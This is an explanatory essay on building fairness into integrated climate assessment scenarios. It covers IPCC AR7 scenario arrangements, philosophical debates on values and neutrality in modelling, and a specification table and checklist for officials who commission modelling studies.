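Much of the evidence about users' needs comes from experts speaking on their behalf. For *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling*, Low, Brutschin and colleagues interviewed 39 specialists in modelling and justice. Many wanted better information on income distribution, vulnerable groups and how climate policy affects different households, and some wanted models to show how much money would flow from rich countries to poor ones. They disagreed about whether global models should supply all this. Some would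 add it to global models, while others would link global models to national ones or give global models a smaller role.

*Climate assessment must be relevant and useful to policymakers* (2016) reports that Katharine Mach and Stéphane Hallegatte argued in *Nature* for assessments that compare risks and benefits at a series of warming levels, from 1.5 °C to above 2.5 °C, so that governments with different goals could each find what they needed. They also wanted assessments to distinguish uncertainty about the Earth from uncertainty about human choices.

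The actions of governments and their advisers are perhaps better evidence. The outline that governments approved for the IPCC's next mitigation report includes national pathways. The European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change used a collection of global scenarios to recommend a 2040 target. According to Pachauri and colleagues, it judged the scenarios by feasibility and international fairness. It then recommended a deeper cut than the median, 90 to 95 percent below 1990 levels, because of Europe's large past emissions.

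Policymakers in Vienna also needed information about public opinion. Chapman, Lamb and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* that model-based plans for home heating there had to change after surveys showed public opposition.

These cases cannot show whether a typical official would value fairer scenarios more than, for example, a better forecast of energy prices. A ministry could find out by asking its staff which missing figure would have changed their last decision.

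### An agenda for equity in scenarios

Pachauri and colleagues want modellers to consider fairness when they design a scenario, instead of dividing up the burden afterwards. A model could start with a separate carbon budget for each region, based on a stated principle such as past responsibility, and track payments between regions as well as each region's emissions.

They also want scenarios that protect a decent standard of living and limit excess consumption. In the middle-of-the-road storyline behind most current scenarios, income inequality already falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years.

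A guaranteed minimum may help the poor less than it seems to. In the earlier example of two regions that each emit 10 units, the cheapest way to cut 9 units leaves the poor region with 4 and the rich one with 7. If emissions stand in for energy use, a minimum of 4 units per region changes nothing. A minimum of 5 moves one unit of cuts to the rich region, but the poor region still loses 6.25 percent of its income, compared with 1.6 percent for the rich one. Pachauri and colleagues recognise this danger and say that modellers must also consider overconsumption and redistribution.

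Their third priority is to involve researchers and communities from underrepresented regions in setting the questions, and to provide lasting funding for this work. Otherwise, consultation may only legitimise decisions that modellers have already made.

Building fairness into a model can hide a political choice inside the software. That is a good reason to run several principles side by side rather than keep only the least-cost rule, which is also a choice about who bears the burden. Pachauri and colleagues accept that sharing the burden remains a political decision that no model can make.

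### The seventh assessment in late 2026

In a letter of 2 February, the IPCC (2026) told governments that it would no longer rely on a single scenario database for its seventh assessment (AR7). Its authors will use several databases that researchers run independently, as well as the published literature, to include a wider range of models and scenarios.

One of these databases, the Scenario Compass Initiative, is close to a living database. According to IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, AR7 authors and other researchers can see what teams submit. The initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* highlights topics of special interest, including equity, justice and societies that do not follow middle-of-the-road trends. This list is a mild form of commissioning, though no team has to respond to it.

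Scenarios also no longer have to be numerical. The IPCC's *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development* asks for qualitative futures and national pathways as well as global ones. National teams that missed the first-draft deadline of 29 September 2026 can still submit work for consideration in the second draft in 2027.

It is less clear whether the next generation of scenarios will come from a wider group of people. IAMC's *Call for SEP Working Group members* describes the group coordinating the scenario framework's development as heavily focused on the Global North, and seeks at least five new members.

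Governments have not agreed when the AR7 reports will appear. Their October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timeline, Carbon Brief reported. Some want all three main reports in 2028, to inform the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress. Others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, with the mitigation report due between September 2028 and July 2029. Under every option, the report would appear after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. On 4 December, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments had approved enough money for work to continue but had again postponed a decision on the timeline.

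### Conditional results as a way to stay neutral

The IPCC gave up commissioning scenarios to protect its neutrality, but philosophers disagree about whether modellers can be neutral at all.

The traditional view is that scientists should estimate probabilities and leave decisions to others. For example, engineers report a 25 percent chance of a flood, and the city decides whether that justifies a higher wall. The philosopher Gregor Betz extends this approach to cases where nobody can justify a probability. Scientists can still report a range, say what would follow from a stated assumption, or weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A modeller can say that the slow pathway would stay affordable if carbon removal cost less than $300 a tonne, without taking a view on whether it will.

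Betz cites as an example the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which includes a scale of terms on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent. In 2007, the IPCC judged it likely that warming under each emissions scenario would be between 40 percent below and 60 percent above the models' average. For an average of 3 °C, that is a range of 1.8 to 4.8 °C.

Critics reply that a scientist can make a claim so safe that it is useless. A purely conditional answer leaves the hardest judgement to the minister, even if the modellers know much more about carbon removal. Some philosophers argue that scientists have a duty to give their judgement when they can and the public needs it. Modellers could state the condition and then say separately how likely they think it is to be met.

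### Values inside the models

Eric Winsberg doubts that scientists can keep social values out of their estimates, even when they try. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, reconstructs his argument in steps:

1. Scientists base probabilities of future climate change on the spread of results from today's climate models.
2. That spread depends on many past choices, such as which physical process to add to a model next.
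3. Evidence often did not settle those choices, and social values filled the gap. Modellers may have worked hardest on surface temperature, for example, because people care about it most.
4. Nobody can now trace the effects of all those choices and correct for them.
5. The probabilities therefore reflect social values.

Parker objects mainly to the third step. A team may add one process before another simply because it already has the computer code. Parker also argues that broader estimates are less sensitive to such choices. If different choices changed a probability from 72 to 78 percent, the IPCC would call the result "likely" either way. But a change from 64 to 68 percent would move the result into the "likely" category, so broad categories reduce the influence of values without removing it.

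Both sides find some support among the people who build integrated assessment models. Beck (2017) interviewed and observed these modellers for *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary*. Many factors besides theory and data influenced their choices, including career considerations and inertia, and they recognised that some choices were partly value judgements.

A modelling choice made for practical reasons can still have unequal effects. A team that models European households in detail because the data are easy to get may not mean to neglect African households, but a minister in Ghana lacks the figures.

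### Mapping alternatives

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, reject the idea that politicians can set goals first and then leave experts to find the means, because people often learn what they want by seeing what achieving it would require.

In one example, a government wants to limit warming to 2 °C at the lowest cost. The cheapest plan uses a lot of bioenergy. Researchers then find that the plan would raise food prices and that clearing land for crops would release more greenhouse gases. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and might even reconsider the 2 °C limit.

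Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want researchers to work like mapmakers. Researchers and the people affected would together define the problem and study several pathways, including their side effects. The public would then debate the results, politicians would choose, and researchers would later check what the policy had done.

The strongest objection is that whoever selects the pathways decides which options people can see. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge this, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other affected groups in the selection, but well-organised groups are likely to have more say than poor farmers. The work would also be slow and expensive, and some governments would not welcome a study of how their policies turned out.

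A ministry can commission a study without first settling the philosophical dispute. It can ask for several alternatives with their side effects, request conditional results, and require modellers to explain any choice that affects the ranking.

### A specification for modellers

The specification below fits on a page. The right-hand column fills it in for the earlier choice between biofuel crops (A) and nuclear power (B), with some invented details.

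| Item | What the official states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who decides what, and by when | The cabinet chooses between A and B next June |
| Options | Everything the decision-maker could really do | A or B, each with and without a law compensating the poor |
| Baseline | What each option is compared with | Policies already in force |
| Groups | Whose results must appear separately | Poor households, other households, small farmers |
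| Outcomes | What to measure, and over what period | Income lost by each group up to 2050, with deaths and lost homes listed separately |
| Fairness | The rule or weights to apply, and alternatives to test | Count a dollar lost by the poor five times, then repeat with weights of one and two |
| Uncertainties | What to vary, separately and together | World emissions, and whether the crops displace small farms |
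| Result that would change the choice | The threshold that matters | The poor would bear more than about 66 percent of the loss on A |
| Reliability | How often the study must be right to be useful | More than three times in four |
| Form of the answer | How to report the results | Ranges with their conditions, plus a list of what the model leaves out |

The threshold is the hardest item to fill in because the official needs rough figures to calculate it, which a quick first run with a simple model can supply. If no plausible result would change the choice, the ministry doesn't need to pay for further modelling, unless it needs the figures for consent or accountability.

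An official can also write a specification to get a convenient answer, for instance by leaving out a strong option. Publishing the specification before the work starts would give farmers, unions and opposition parties a chance to object. The ministry could invite the modellers to add one option of their own.

### Signs of a poor report

| Sign | What the official should ask for |
|---|---|
| The report gives only averages or totals | Results for every group in the specification |
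| It ranks the options without naming a rule of fairness | The rule, and whether another rule would change the ranking |
| It describes a scenario as a forecast | The assumptions behind it, and any evidence that they will hold |
| It presents the median of a collection as the likeliest outcome | How the scenarios got into the collection, and how many runs failed |
| It shows where emissions fall but not who pays | The costs and transfers for each region |
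| It gives one exact figure | A range, and the assumption that moves the figure most |
| It never mentions the threshold | The chance, or at least the conditions, of crossing it |

A single sentence can have several of these faults. A report on the earlier two-region example might state: "Emissions will fall by 45 percent, at a cost of 270." A more useful version would be: "If both regions charge 60 per unit of emissions, emissions will fall by 45 percent. Without a transfer, the poor region will lose 9 percent of its income and the rich region 0.9 percent. With a transfer of 135, each will lose 2.25 percent. We chose this division of the cuts because it has the lowest total cost, and we have not assessed whether it is fair."
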